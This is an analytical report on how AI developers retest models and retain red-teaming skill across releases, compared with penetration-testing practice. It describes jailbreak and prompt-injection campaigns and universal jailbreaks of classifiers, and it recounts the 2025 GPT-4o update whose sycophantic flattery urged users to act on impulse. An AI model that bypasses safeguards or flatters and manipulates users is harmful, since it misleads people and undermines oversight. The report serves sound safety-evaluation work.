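Even a good test changes as people maintain it. OpenAI slightly updated several of its alignment tests between Astra's release on 3 September 2026 and the release of two smaller models on 22 September. In one of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, tried to get around a refused action in 5% of runs before the update and 7.3% after it. The rate rose by almost half with no apparent change to the model, though some of the difference may be chance. OpenAI reran the older models on the new version, which allows a fair comparison with newer ones, but it can do this only while it keeps the old models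 available.

### Old attacks against new ones

The greatest weakness of a stored collection is that it contains only attacks somebody has already found. These attacks are fixed, whereas an adaptive attack changes in response to the system being tested. When researchers try both kinds on the same system, the adaptive attacks often have a much higher success rate.

CAISI tested agents that ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which resisted previously tested hijacking attacks much better than the version before it. CAISI and the British institute then held a red teaming exercise to develop attacks for the new version. They worked on a random set of AgentDojo's office tasks and measured success on others they had held back. The best old attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81% of the time.

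A retest with only the old attacks would have correctly shown that the new version was better, but it would have greatly overstated how safe it was. The red teamers' new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so they were not specific to office tasks.

Nasr and colleagues studied 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original reports. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to break it, such as an automated search or a model trained to write attacks, and adapted it to the target. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They also ran a contest with over 500 people. In one comparison, the participants beat every scenario, while a fixed attack beat none.

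These figures show that a determined attacker with plenty of computing power can break the defences, but not how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Many of the defences were also research methods rather than the full protection around a commercial product.

More recently, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reported the same gap, with some of the best defences against fixed attacks still letting through up to 50% of adaptive ones. That percentage comes from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the rate across all cases could be much lower.

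GPT-6 Astra is the most relevant example of continuity between models because OpenAI both retested old jailbreaks on it and searched for new ones. OpenAI found no material regressions when it retested jailbreaks from earlier periods. Old hacking jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, produced no successful attacks on its benchmark. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and it then added protections against them.

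OpenAI does not report how many new jailbreaks it found. Much of its internal red teaming used the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, so outsiders would have had a harder time finding these jailbreaks. Still, a developer that ran only the regression tests would have missed them.

None of these comparisons measures whether returning testers find more than new ones, but they do show that a file of old attacks can't replace fresh attacks on the new model. Machines could increasingly carry out those fresh attacks. In one part of its automated red teaming, OpenAI used roughly 200,000 GPU-hours on Astra alone, not counting the computing for the attacker models. A company can keep an automated attacker between releases, and the attacker may preserve some of what human testers taught it. People still outperformed the automated methods of 2025 in some settings, according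 to Nasr and colleagues, but those methods have improved since.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A problem can be turned into a test only once someone has defined it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

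OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. Its automatic test results were generally good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

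OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. It chose to rely on good scores over a few people's unease. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that this had been a mistake. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

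The cause also shows why retraining makes regressions hard to predict. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The testers were OpenAI's own staff, and the company heard their concerns before the launch, so short contracts did not cause this failure. The concerns were hard to turn into a test because one flattering answer may be harmless, and the problem was a pattern across many conversations. Building a test would have required recognising the pattern, collecting examples and deciding how much flattery was too much. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let testers' judgements block a launch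 even when the numbers looked good.

A temporary outside tester would probably have found it harder to raise the same concern. In OpenAI's usual reporting format, testers can record a general impression only in the notes. Someone new to GPT-4o might not have formed that impression, since people who know how the previous version sounded can most easily notice a change in tone.

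## Do people get better at attacking models with practice?

A developer loses a lot by replacing its testers if attacking models is a skill that takes months to learn, but little if anyone clever can do it well on their first day. There is good evidence that some people do much better than others, but very little on whether the same person improves with practice.

### Differences between people

In 2022 Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk to an AI assistant and get it to say harmful things. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the 38,961 attacks that resulted. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they had, so nobody could look skilled by choosing an easy target. Another model scored how harmful the assistant's answers were, and by this measure some workers were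 particularly effective.

About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, but the number of attacks is a poor sign of skill. Anthropic paid most workers per set of five conversations, and some saved time by reusing a template with a word or two changed. People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. When three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations, agreement among them and the original attacker was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The analysis also treats each worker's ability as fixed, so it can't show whether anyone improved.

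Recent public contests are just as lopsided. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent-hijacking contest that CAISI also wrote about. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes.

Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that a small number of skilled people had a large influence on the results. But the two percentages are the same, which points to persistence at least as much as skill. If the same 50 people led on both counts, the figures work out like this:

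| | Top 50 participants | Other 414 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per person | About 4,800 | About 79 |
| Successes per person | About 152 | About 2.5 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 3.2% | 3.2% |

The percentages are rounded, and small errors in them would affect the comparison of success rates. If the top 50 made 86% of the attempts and had 90% of the successes, they succeeded about one and a half times as often as everyone else. The best attackers may also have spent more time on the hardest targets. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and although the organisers hid the models' names, a participant would soon notice which ones were harder to break.

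The record of who found the most powerful attacks is better evidence of unusual ability. Dziemian and colleagues searched for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three different scenarios, and found five. In four of them, every attack came from a single person. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The search relied on similar text, so it could have missed people who had the same idea but worded it differently. Even so, a developer that hired 46 of the 464 participants at random would have had only a one-in-ten chance of getting the person behind the largest group.

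These differences matter more when the target is harder to attack. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 11 challenges and 217 active players. About 98% of the players solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. Some of those who didn't solve it may have run out of time or interest. If the pattern is general, almost any competent tester could attack a weakly protected model, but a developer with strong safeguards would depend on a minority of them.

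Gray Swan ran an earlier and larger contest in spring 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports almost 2,000 participants, 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes against 22 models. Neither contest's report tracks participants across the two, so it is unclear how many of the earlier winners returned or whether they did better the second time. Gray Swan, which plans to hold more contests, ran both on the same platform, so it presumably has the account records to find out.

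### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic has repeatedly invited outsiders to attack its "constitutional classifiers", separate AI models that check a user's messages and the main model's answers and block dangerous content. In two early tests, participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field.

The first attempt was a two-month bounty, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, of whom 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours each, though the total could be anywhere from about 3,200 to 7,400.

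The testers submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. When answers had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, the most successful tester got answers to six questions across all their reports. The group included experienced red teamers, so experience alone was evidently not enough. But the prototype was an unusually hard target, because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.

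A high score in the bounty didn't always reflect skill at getting past the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading. That also takes some skill, but a developer that rehired its top scorers might get people who are good at exploiting the grading and not necessarily at getting past classifiers.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version of the system to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's website post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nearly 14,000 people tried, but only 339 got past the first question. These 339 spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four got past all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, and another was a borderline case.

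All four finished on the sixth or seventh day. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week, so the target stayed equally hard while people learned about it. If each of the four had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance of all four finishing on the last two would have been 0.7%.

The timing has other possible explanations. The challenge had eight levels, so a person who worked steadily and never improved would also have finished late. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, which probably increased effort, and participants may have shared tips. The timing is consistent with people learning to beat this particular system, but it can't show that they would have been better at beating the next one.

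The result bears more directly on short engagements. A test that ended after five days would have found nobody able to get through, even with hundreds of capable people trying, and the British institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

### Why falling success does not show falling skill

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes attempts by its expert red teamers to break two leading AI systems released six months apart. They found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system in 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. The second system took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new attack. The institute does not name the systems, so they may come from different companies.

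These times depend heavily on the target. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gives about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak that took the institute's staff six hours to find worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to break four leading models under identical conditions, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

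They also depend on the tester. A simple way to think about it is:

successes per hour = skill ÷ difficulty

An outsider sees only how many successful attacks testers make per hour. That rate depends on both the testers' skill and the model's safeguards, which developers strengthen while testers gain experience. If testers become twice as skilled while the model becomes four times as hard to break, the rate falls by half, and anyone who looked only at the rate would think the testers had got worse.

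Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama 2 models measured robustness by counting how many prompts each red teamer found per hour that made the model break its rules. This measure also depends on the testers' skill. For Meta's smallest model, the count fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. The model became four times as hard to break if the testers' skill stayed the same, or eight times as hard if their skill doubled. But if Meta had replaced its best people with beginners who were half as good, the same drop would have meant that the model became only twice as hard to break.

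A developer that changes its testers between models therefore makes its own safety figures harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute's figures have the same problem. The institute has tested more than 30 systems since November 2023, and if its experts improved between the two tests, the safeguards got more than 40 times harder to break. It expects a novice would take "far longer" than seven hours on the second system, so it clearly thinks skill matters, but the report gives no novice times.

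FAR.AI's attacks never produced a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000. According to a blog post by the security company Penligent that summarises OpenAI's system card, the British institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was released, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the attacks the institute reported, so the two results don't conflict. The difference could come from better safeguards at release, more skilled attackers at the institute, or both.

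One way around the problem is to watch people attack models that don't change. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the success rate stayed roughly constant as attempts accumulated. This is the best available evidence against rapid learning. However, participants who had beaten the easy scenarios may have moved on to harder ones, and the organisers added new scenarios during the contest. Either could have hidden an improvement.

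Against several models, successes also suddenly came faster for a period, perhaps because somebody found an attack that worked and then reused it. Skilled red teaming may involve long stretches with few successes, followed by a discovery that makes the next few hundred attempts easy. If so, average successes per hour is a poor measure of skill, because a good tester whose contract ended just before the discovery would look mediocre.

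### An experiment with returning and new testers

Researchers could separate testers' learning from model hardening by giving experienced and new testers the same model at the same time. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI red teaming. The rough design below would answer most of the question.

A developer recruits about 130 qualified people who have never tested its models and randomly divides them into four groups. Two of the groups practise for 40 hours. Some months later, all four groups get 40 hours with a new checkpoint that none of them has seen.

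| Group | Preparation | What a comparison with the new testers measures |
|---|---|---|
| New | None | — |
| Briefed | The earlier testers' reports and transcripts | How much written records pass on |
| Returning | 40 hours on the developer's previous model | The full value of coming back |
| Practised elsewhere | 40 hours on other companies' models | How much of the skill is general |

Without the random division, returning testers might look better simply because developers are likely to rehire the people who did best. All testers would need the same instructions, tools and pay, and graders should not know which group a tester belonged to.

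The briefed group's results are probably the most useful to a developer. If they match the returning group's, good records can make up for a change of testers, and the developer doesn't need to rehire the previous ones. If they are no better than the new group's, either the records were poor or the useful knowledge was tacit.

The main measure would be the time each tester needs to find a first serious jailbreak, and the second would be the number of different failures each tester finds. Some testers would find nothing in 40 hours, and the analysis would have to account for them, because leaving them out would make every group look faster than it was.

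The experiment needs many people because testers differ so much. Suppose that about two-thirds of testers take between 0.4 and 2.7 times as long as a typical tester. The researchers would then need about 33 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that experience halves the time. To detect a 25% reduction, they would need about 190 in each group.

With 33 people in each group, the final test would take 5,280 hours, and the practice beforehand another 2,640. The final test alone would take only slightly more than the estimated effort in Anthropic's bounty, so a large developer could afford it. Outside researchers could run a cheaper version on successive models with downloadable weights. But safeguards on those models are usually much weaker, and practice may matter less when almost anyone can get past them.

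### How long the skill stays useful

A tester's old attacks can lose much of their value when a new model comes out. Dziemian and colleagues retried 2,679 successful attacks from their contest on all the contest models and some others. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of them had first succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes the drop look a little larger than it should. Still, a tester who came back with these attacks would have found that roughly two-thirds of the ones that used to work no longer did.

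Even so, 16% is much better than nothing. A returning tester with 100 attacks on file might have started with 16 that worked. A new tester could do the same with the file if the developer kept it and handed it over.

General methods seem to last longer than individual attacks. Two of the three kinds of attack with the highest success rates in the contest were forms of social engineering, manipulating a target as a con artist would. Researchers had already written about both at length. A tester who had understood these methods a year or two earlier would still have found them useful, but so would a new tester who had read the literature.

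Testers may also benefit from knowing one company's models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that related models, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had similar weaknesses, and attacks that worked on one tended to work on the other. This is a reason to rehire a developer's former testers instead of equally experienced people from elsewhere, at least until the developer makes a large change to its safeguards.

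Subject knowledge probably lasts longest. A chemist's understanding of reactions doesn't go out of date when a company releases a new model. It may even become more valuable, because fewer people can tell whether an advanced answer is correct. OpenAI noted in 2024 that as models become more capable, people will need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

### Testers who came back

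Separate contracts can go to the same person. Torin van den Bulk, of the security consultancy ControlPlane, was an outside red teamer for four OpenAI products: GPT-4o, the web-browsing agent Operator, o3-mini and Deep Research. *OpenAI*, ControlPlane's own account of this work, links it to OpenAI's Red Teaming Network. So at least one person seems to have worked repeatedly through the network, although it didn't promise anyone a second project.

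The four products came out within about a year of each other, so one person could have applied much of what they learned from earlier tests to later ones. But the account doesn't show whether the fourth test benefited from the first three. It also has an obvious commercial purpose, and much of it summarises OpenAI's published results for the whole group of testers.

ControlPlane mentions that OpenAI publicly acknowledges outside testers in its system cards. Where these acknowledgements include names, anybody could compare the lists and count how many testers returned for each new model. This would be an easy way to measure turnover, though it would not show who had been invited back and declined.

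Repeat testing is easier to see among organisations than among individuals. The British institute tested GPT-5.5 and then GPT-5.6, and it has worked on several generations of Anthropic's safeguards. Gray Swan carried lessons from one public contest to the next. In one small but clear example, Dziemian and colleagues used experience from earlier contests to decide how strictly to judge an attack.

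Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018, is the best-known permanent team. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the team reports more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. It tests whatever Microsoft is about to release, so its targets keep changing. It has also put some of its methods into PyRIT, a free tool that other testers can use.

This arrangement gives a team far more practice than an outsider with two weeks a year could get. It should also make learning easier to measure, because the team has years of records on the same testers. Microsoft does not seem to have published a comparison of its experienced and newer testers. The example of its red team suggests that a company can organise red teaming as a continuing job, but doesn't show how much better the tests are as a result.

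### Moving the skill into software

A developer can keep an automated attacker from one release to the next, so turnover among human testers matters much less if software can hold most of what a skilled red teamer knows.

Automated attack software already draws on a good deal of human skill. To produce training data for its classifiers, Anthropic gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it write new ones. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) describes attacker models that work similarly, guided by examples people have selected. It cites evidence that the most capable of them performed about as well as experienced human red teamers, and models have improved a great deal since then. Automated methods with access to a model's internal workings can also find strange inputs that people are unlikely to think of.

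The newest systems can learn from their own attempts. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) presents an agent that turns its experience across many cases into one written guide and checks proposed revisions against the current version on cases it has set aside. The guide is in ordinary language, so a person could read it too. A departing tester would ideally leave behind something similar, but few have the time or incentive to write it.

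*RedEvoAgent* also cites Trace2Skill, a work on agents in general, in which a single document of combined lessons was more useful than a system for looking up individual past cases. The same might be true of human testers. A developer that keeps thousands of transcripts might help its next team more by giving them ten pages on what the transcripts have in common than by giving them the transcripts themselves.

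For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used both outside jailbreak testers and its automated attackers. OpenAI can keep using those attackers, but an outside firm that builds one may take it away when the contract ends. The developer would then lose the tool, as it loses a human tester's knowledge when they leave.

The clearest example of people finding what automation missed comes from Anthropic's classifiers. In automated tests, the improved system blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, and Sharma and colleagues found that no single method of disguising the ten test questions got answers to all of them. They took this as a sign that the system would resist universal jailbreaks. Within a week of opening, the public challenge had received a universal jailbreak. However, the automated attacks didn't adapt to the system's responses, and the two tests used different questions, so a modern automated attacker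 might also have found it.

People also notice faults outside the part of the system the test is meant to cover. During the earlier bounty, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but a mistake in the surrounding software then let a short piece of it through. A program that tested only the classifier could not have found this. One that attacked the complete product might have, but somebody would still have needed to trace the fault to the surrounding software.

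By the middle of 2026, outside experts were still finding serious failures that the developer's own testing had not prevented. The British institute's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 kept working throughout long hacking tasks and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. Penligent reports that after OpenAI fixed them, the institute still expected further red teaming to find similar ones. The institute's experts may well use automated tools too, so this case doesn't cleanly compare people with software. But it does show that a developer with very capable automated attackers could still learn something important from a skilled outside team, and had reason to ask the same team back.

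## How does penetration testing carry knowledge from one test to the next?

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find weaknesses that an intruder could exploit. Organisations have bought these tests as separate short jobs for decades, often from a new firm each time, so the trade has dealt with departing testers for much longer than AI developers have. It relies mainly on the client to retain knowledge between tests, through practices that preserve findings better than skill. Testers record their findings in a common form, the client keeps a list of what still needs fixing, and in some industries a rule sets the date of the next test.

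### One test from scope to repair

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the American standards agency NIST, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The guide is old, but testers follow much the same order under the *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). CHECK is the NCSC's scheme for approving firms that test government systems and critical infrastructure.

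In the planning phase, the client and the testers agree on the scope and on rules of engagement, which list the people involved and the systems, methods and working hours allowed. Under CHECK, the client should also hand over its network diagrams, its security procedures and a current vulnerability report, if it has one. Knowledge from an earlier test can reach the new testers through these documents, but the vulnerability report might come from an automatic scan rather than from the last testers, and a client without one can still go ahead with the test.

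Within a single test, CHECK requires a team leader who attends the scoping meeting but doesn't run the test to pass on everything relevant to the colleague who does. The standard has no such rule for passing knowledge to the team leader of a test a year later, who may work for another company.

During discovery, testers map the network, list the programs running on it and compare them with databases of known flaws. Then they attack. They usually learn something new about the network from a partial success, so they return to discovery. For instance, a tester who breaks into a web server can use it to attack machines that nobody could reach from outside. As with a red teamer's search for a jailbreak, the final result shows little of how the tester got there.

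Testers keep a log as they work. Scarfone and colleagues want it to record the date, time, tester, machines, tool and exact command for every action, partly so that the client can tell its testers from a real intruder. The log also includes failed attempts, which are missing from OpenAI's list of common elements for a red teaming report. When testers try to trick employees into giving up their passwords, Scarfone and colleagues ask that the final report also include the tactics that failed.

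The log may not last. Once a CHECK client confirms that it has the report, the testing firm must either erase the test data or move it to a secure store for a limited period. Scarfone and colleagues mention that some organisations bar outside testers from the data as soon as the testers submit the final report. These precautions make sense, since a stolen log would help an attacker break in. But a tester who comes back a year later may have no detailed record of their own work unless the client kept one.

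CHECK testers must rate every finding in their report as high, medium, low or informational, list the affected machines, describe the likely impact and offer a solution. If they lower a severity rating, they must explain why. In the invented case, this rule would have made the chemist write down that she chose "moderate" because the missing step was in textbooks. It probably wouldn't have captured her suspicion that the same approach could produce something worse, because CHECK testers are supposed to confirm a flaw whenever they can.

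The client then repairs what it can. Scarfone and colleagues recommend trying each fix on a test system first, then applying it and checking that it worked. They point out that a retest can confirm a fix only if it copies the original test exactly, so the retesters need a good record of it. Some clients skip the retest and have the responsible staff sign a document listing the repairs. This is cheaper, but the client has only its staff's word that the repairs worked.

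### How long tests last

There is no reliable average for the length of a penetration test, because a test of one website has little in common with a test of a bank. Claranet (2024), a security firm, gives the example of one day of testing followed by one day of reporting. Scarfone and colleagues use a one-month test as an example, with weekly meetings and daily reports while the attacks are under way. In a threat-led test, which imitates the likely attackers of a particular organisation, the execution can take three to four months, according to Bureau Veritas' *What is Threat Led Penetration Testing and why does DORA require it?*

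A penetration tester would therefore not be surprised to get a week with a new AI model, which is roughly the median for recent outside tests, but would consider that short for a system of comparable importance. CHECK firms and their clients must agree on "a realistic amount of time" for a thorough test, although the NCSC doesn't define it in days.

Penetration testers often get far more notice. The British housing ministry (MHCLG) tells teams in its internal instructions, *How to arrange and manage penetration tests*, to book a test three months ahead and agree the dates with the testers based on the project's size. With three months' notice, Anthropic would have had to book testing for Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing Opus 4.5, because the models came out only 73 days apart.

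### What the next tester inherits

The most useful thing testers inherit from earlier tests is a shared name for each flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives every publicly known flaw in a software product its own number. The American government's National Vulnerability Database adds a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with a published formula called CVSS.

In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through a Windows flaw known as CVE-2017-0144. Microsoft had already released a patch, as the NCSC recalls in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), but many organisations had not installed it. A tester who has never seen a hospital's network or met its previous testers can still scan it for that flaw in minutes. Testers across the trade share this knowledge, so it isn't lost when a contract ends.

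Shared names such as CVE numbers work only for flaws in products that many organisations use. In its tests of financial firms, the Bank of England found staff keeping passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares. A spreadsheet on one bank's shared drive has no CVE number, so the next tester will have to find it again unless the client passes on the old report.

The client records these local problems in its own tracker, which American government agencies call a plan of action and milestones. It lists every open finding with a deadline and the work, people and money needed, and the agency updates it as staff complete each item. A client that keeps such records for several years can see which kinds of flaw keep appearing and how long repairs usually take. The tracker works equally well whether or not the same testers return, which is probably why penetration testing can tolerate so much turnover.

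CHECK also requires approved firms to send the NCSC their reports on all systems classified below SECRET. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) explains this requirement to clients, some of whom dislike it. The NCSC uses the reports to check the firms' work and to look for weaknesses that many organisations share, then publishes advice without naming anyone. The next tester of a system doesn't see the old report this way, but can learn from the advice what tends to go wrong.

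The CHECK scheme also has rules meant to maintain testers' skills. Every team leader must be a permanent employee of the testing firm, and a firm must carry out CHECK tests regularly to remain a member. The firm also needs a training plan for each tester, which may include two NCSC events a year for team leaders. By contrast, an expert in OpenAI's Red Teaming Network could have had only five hours of practice in a year.

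Many organisations have some in-house testers. The British government's guidance for its digital services, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, recommends in-house testing because it costs less and teams can do it more often. It also tells teams to bring in a third party before a service opens to the public, but not to rely on third parties alone. NHS Digital's *Data Security Standard 9* says that testers borrowed from a partner organisation are cheap and independent, but their knowledge of networks may be too general for the site they are testing.

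Some security firms sell continuous testing by subscription, usually combining automatic scans throughout the year with occasional manual testing. Scarfone and colleagues recommended a similar combination in 2008. The scans find known flaws soon after they appear, which leaves human testers more time for the rest of the testing. Scarfone and colleagues also advised test teams to keep a standard set of tools ready to install, so that new members can start with the same tools as the others.

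### Rules that force a return visit

A commercial client may prefer not to pay for a second test, but businesses that handle payment card data have less choice. Requirement 11.4 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) covers penetration testing.

The European Union has stricter rules for important financial firms under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Article 26 of the act, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires threat-led penetration tests of the firms that regulators select. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the details, and the reference site *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full* gives the main time limits. The tests grew out of TIBER-EU, a framework that European central banks have used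 since 2018 and revised in 2025 to match the new law.

| | Payment card data (PCI DSS 11.4) | Selected EU financial firms (DORA, threat-led tests) |
|---|---|---|
| How often | At least every 12 months, and after any significant upgrade or change | At least every three years, unless the regulator changes the interval |
| Minimum length | None | 12 weeks of active attacks on live systems |
| Who may test | Qualified employees or outsiders, if they are independent of the people they are testing | Outsiders only, for the most significant banks. Other firms may use employees but must hire outsiders for every third test |
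| What follows | The business corrects exploitable flaws according to their risk, then repeats the testing to verify the corrections | The attackers report within four weeks. Attackers and defenders review the test together, and the defenders report, within ten weeks |

The most valuable penetration testing rule for AI testing may be the PCI DSS requirement to test again after fixing a flaw. An assessor examines the results to confirm that the fix was checked, so a business can't just say it has fixed the flaw. When OpenAI fixed the hacking jailbreak that the British institute had found in GPT-5.5, a similar rule would have let it use its own red teamers for the retest, provided they were independent enough, but would have required it to show an assessor the results.

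Under PCI DSS, companies that process card data for others must test the barriers between that data and the rest of their networks every six months, twice as often as other companies, because their networks tend to be larger and change more often. By the same reasoning, every new AI model is a significant change and would need a new test. An update to an existing model, such as the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025, might also need one.

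The standard requires a business to keep its test results and repair records for at least 12 months, and to use a testing method that takes account of the threats and vulnerabilities of the past 12 months. That is just long enough to reach the next annual test. A business could delete its 2024 results in 2025 and be unable to tell in 2026 that an old flaw had returned. Requirement 11.4 also doesn't oblige anyone to show a new tester the old report.

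The PCI Security Standards Council also says that a test that finds nothing is "typically indicative of shortcomings of the penetration tester" rather than a sign that the system is secure. AI developers tend to present an unsuccessful red team as evidence that their safeguards work. Sometimes it is, but a reader needs to know who the testers were, how long they had and whether they had bypassed a similar system's safeguards before.

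DORA deals with long gaps by making each test thorough. Twelve weeks of active testing is 60 working days, three times the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations of general-purpose AI. But testers attack a firm on the minimum schedule for only 12 weeks in 156, or about 8% of the time. If a testing team forgot a bank's systems as slowly as Lockheed forgot how to build the TriStar, it would have about a quarter of its knowledge left when it returned 33 months later. Banks also have ordinary tests between the threat-led ones. FMA's *DORA*, guidance from the Austrian financial regulator, describes testing critical systems at least once a year and after major changes, with proof that the firm has dealt with the vulnerabilities.

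The joint review may pass on more tacit knowledge than any report. Testers call it purple teaming, because it mixes the red team of attackers with the blue team of defenders. The two sides go over the attack together, so the defenders can ask why the attackers tried one route and abandoned another, and what would have stopped them. When the attackers leave, the defenders stay at the bank with what they have learned. The four steps that Ahmad and colleagues describe for an OpenAI campaign don't include such a meeting. A developer could add one for a few days' pay, and the invented chemist could use it to mention her two near misses.

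### What penetration testing forgets

The same problems often come back despite these arrangements. In 2025 the Bank of England and its fellow regulators reviewed 13 threat-led tests of British financial firms, in which the attackers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. The weaknesses were mostly familiar, such as unpatched systems, weak passwords and staff who fell for phishing. The regulators warn that quick fixes often leave in place the deeper faults that cause vulnerabilities to recur, such as poor records of which machines a firm owns.

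The regulators do not say how many of the 469 tactics would also have worked in the same firm's previous test. That number would be the best measure of what a client has forgotten, and testing firms or regulators with several years of reports could calculate it. Good public figures on repeated findings seem scarce.

Scarfone and colleagues describe administrators who tighten their security settings before a test and restore the old ones afterwards, which makes the report misleading once the test is over. Unannounced tests help prevent this, which is one reason most people at a bank don't know when a threat-led test is under way.

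The best numbers on incomplete fixes come from software makers rather than from penetration tests. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, also tracks "zero-days", flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has released a fix. In *2022 0-day In-the-Wild Exploitation…so far* (2022), Maddie Stone of Project Zero counted 18 zero-days that had come to light in the first half of that year. At least nine were variants of flaws that the makers had already patched, and four of the nine were variants of zero-days from the year before. Stone later counted 41 zero-days for the whole of 2022, of which 17 were variants.

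In several of these cases, the maker had blocked the route one attacker used without fixing the underlying flaw, so attackers reached it by another route. Stone concluded that more complete patches and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days. The makers had the source code, a working example of the attack and some of the world's best security engineers. AI developers who train a model to refuse one jailbreak usually understand the cause far less well.

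These figures cover only flaws that attackers were caught exploiting, and attackers have good reason to start with something that nearly works. The figures therefore do not mean that half of all patches fail.

Stone also investigated a flaw in the software behind Apple's Safari browser. The developers fixed it completely in 2013 but reintroduced it in 2016 while reorganising the code. It stayed there for about five years, until attackers were found using it in early 2022. The project had kept its code and the full history of every change, but no test failed when the flaw came back.

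### How well the comparison holds

A software fix is easier to check than a retrained model. An engineer can read the changed lines of code and see which inputs they affect. Running the old attack once is usually enough to test the fix, whereas a model may need hundreds of runs. But the difference is one of degree, because Project Zero's variants show that software can also pass a retest of one attack and remain vulnerable to similar ones.

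Some parts of an AI product are ordinary software, including the code that failed during Anthropic's classifier bounty. Engineers can fix faults in that software and test the fixes in the usual way, and a tracker of open findings would suit such faults well. This approach works less well for failures inside the model itself.

Usually only parts of a network change. The housing ministry's examples of a significant change include a new cloud provider, a new outside partner and a new kind of personal data, and testers can work out from each of these where to look. Last year's report is still a fair description of everything else. But retraining an AI model can change any part of its behaviour, so AI testers can rely less on inherited reports and have more reason to repeat all the old tests.

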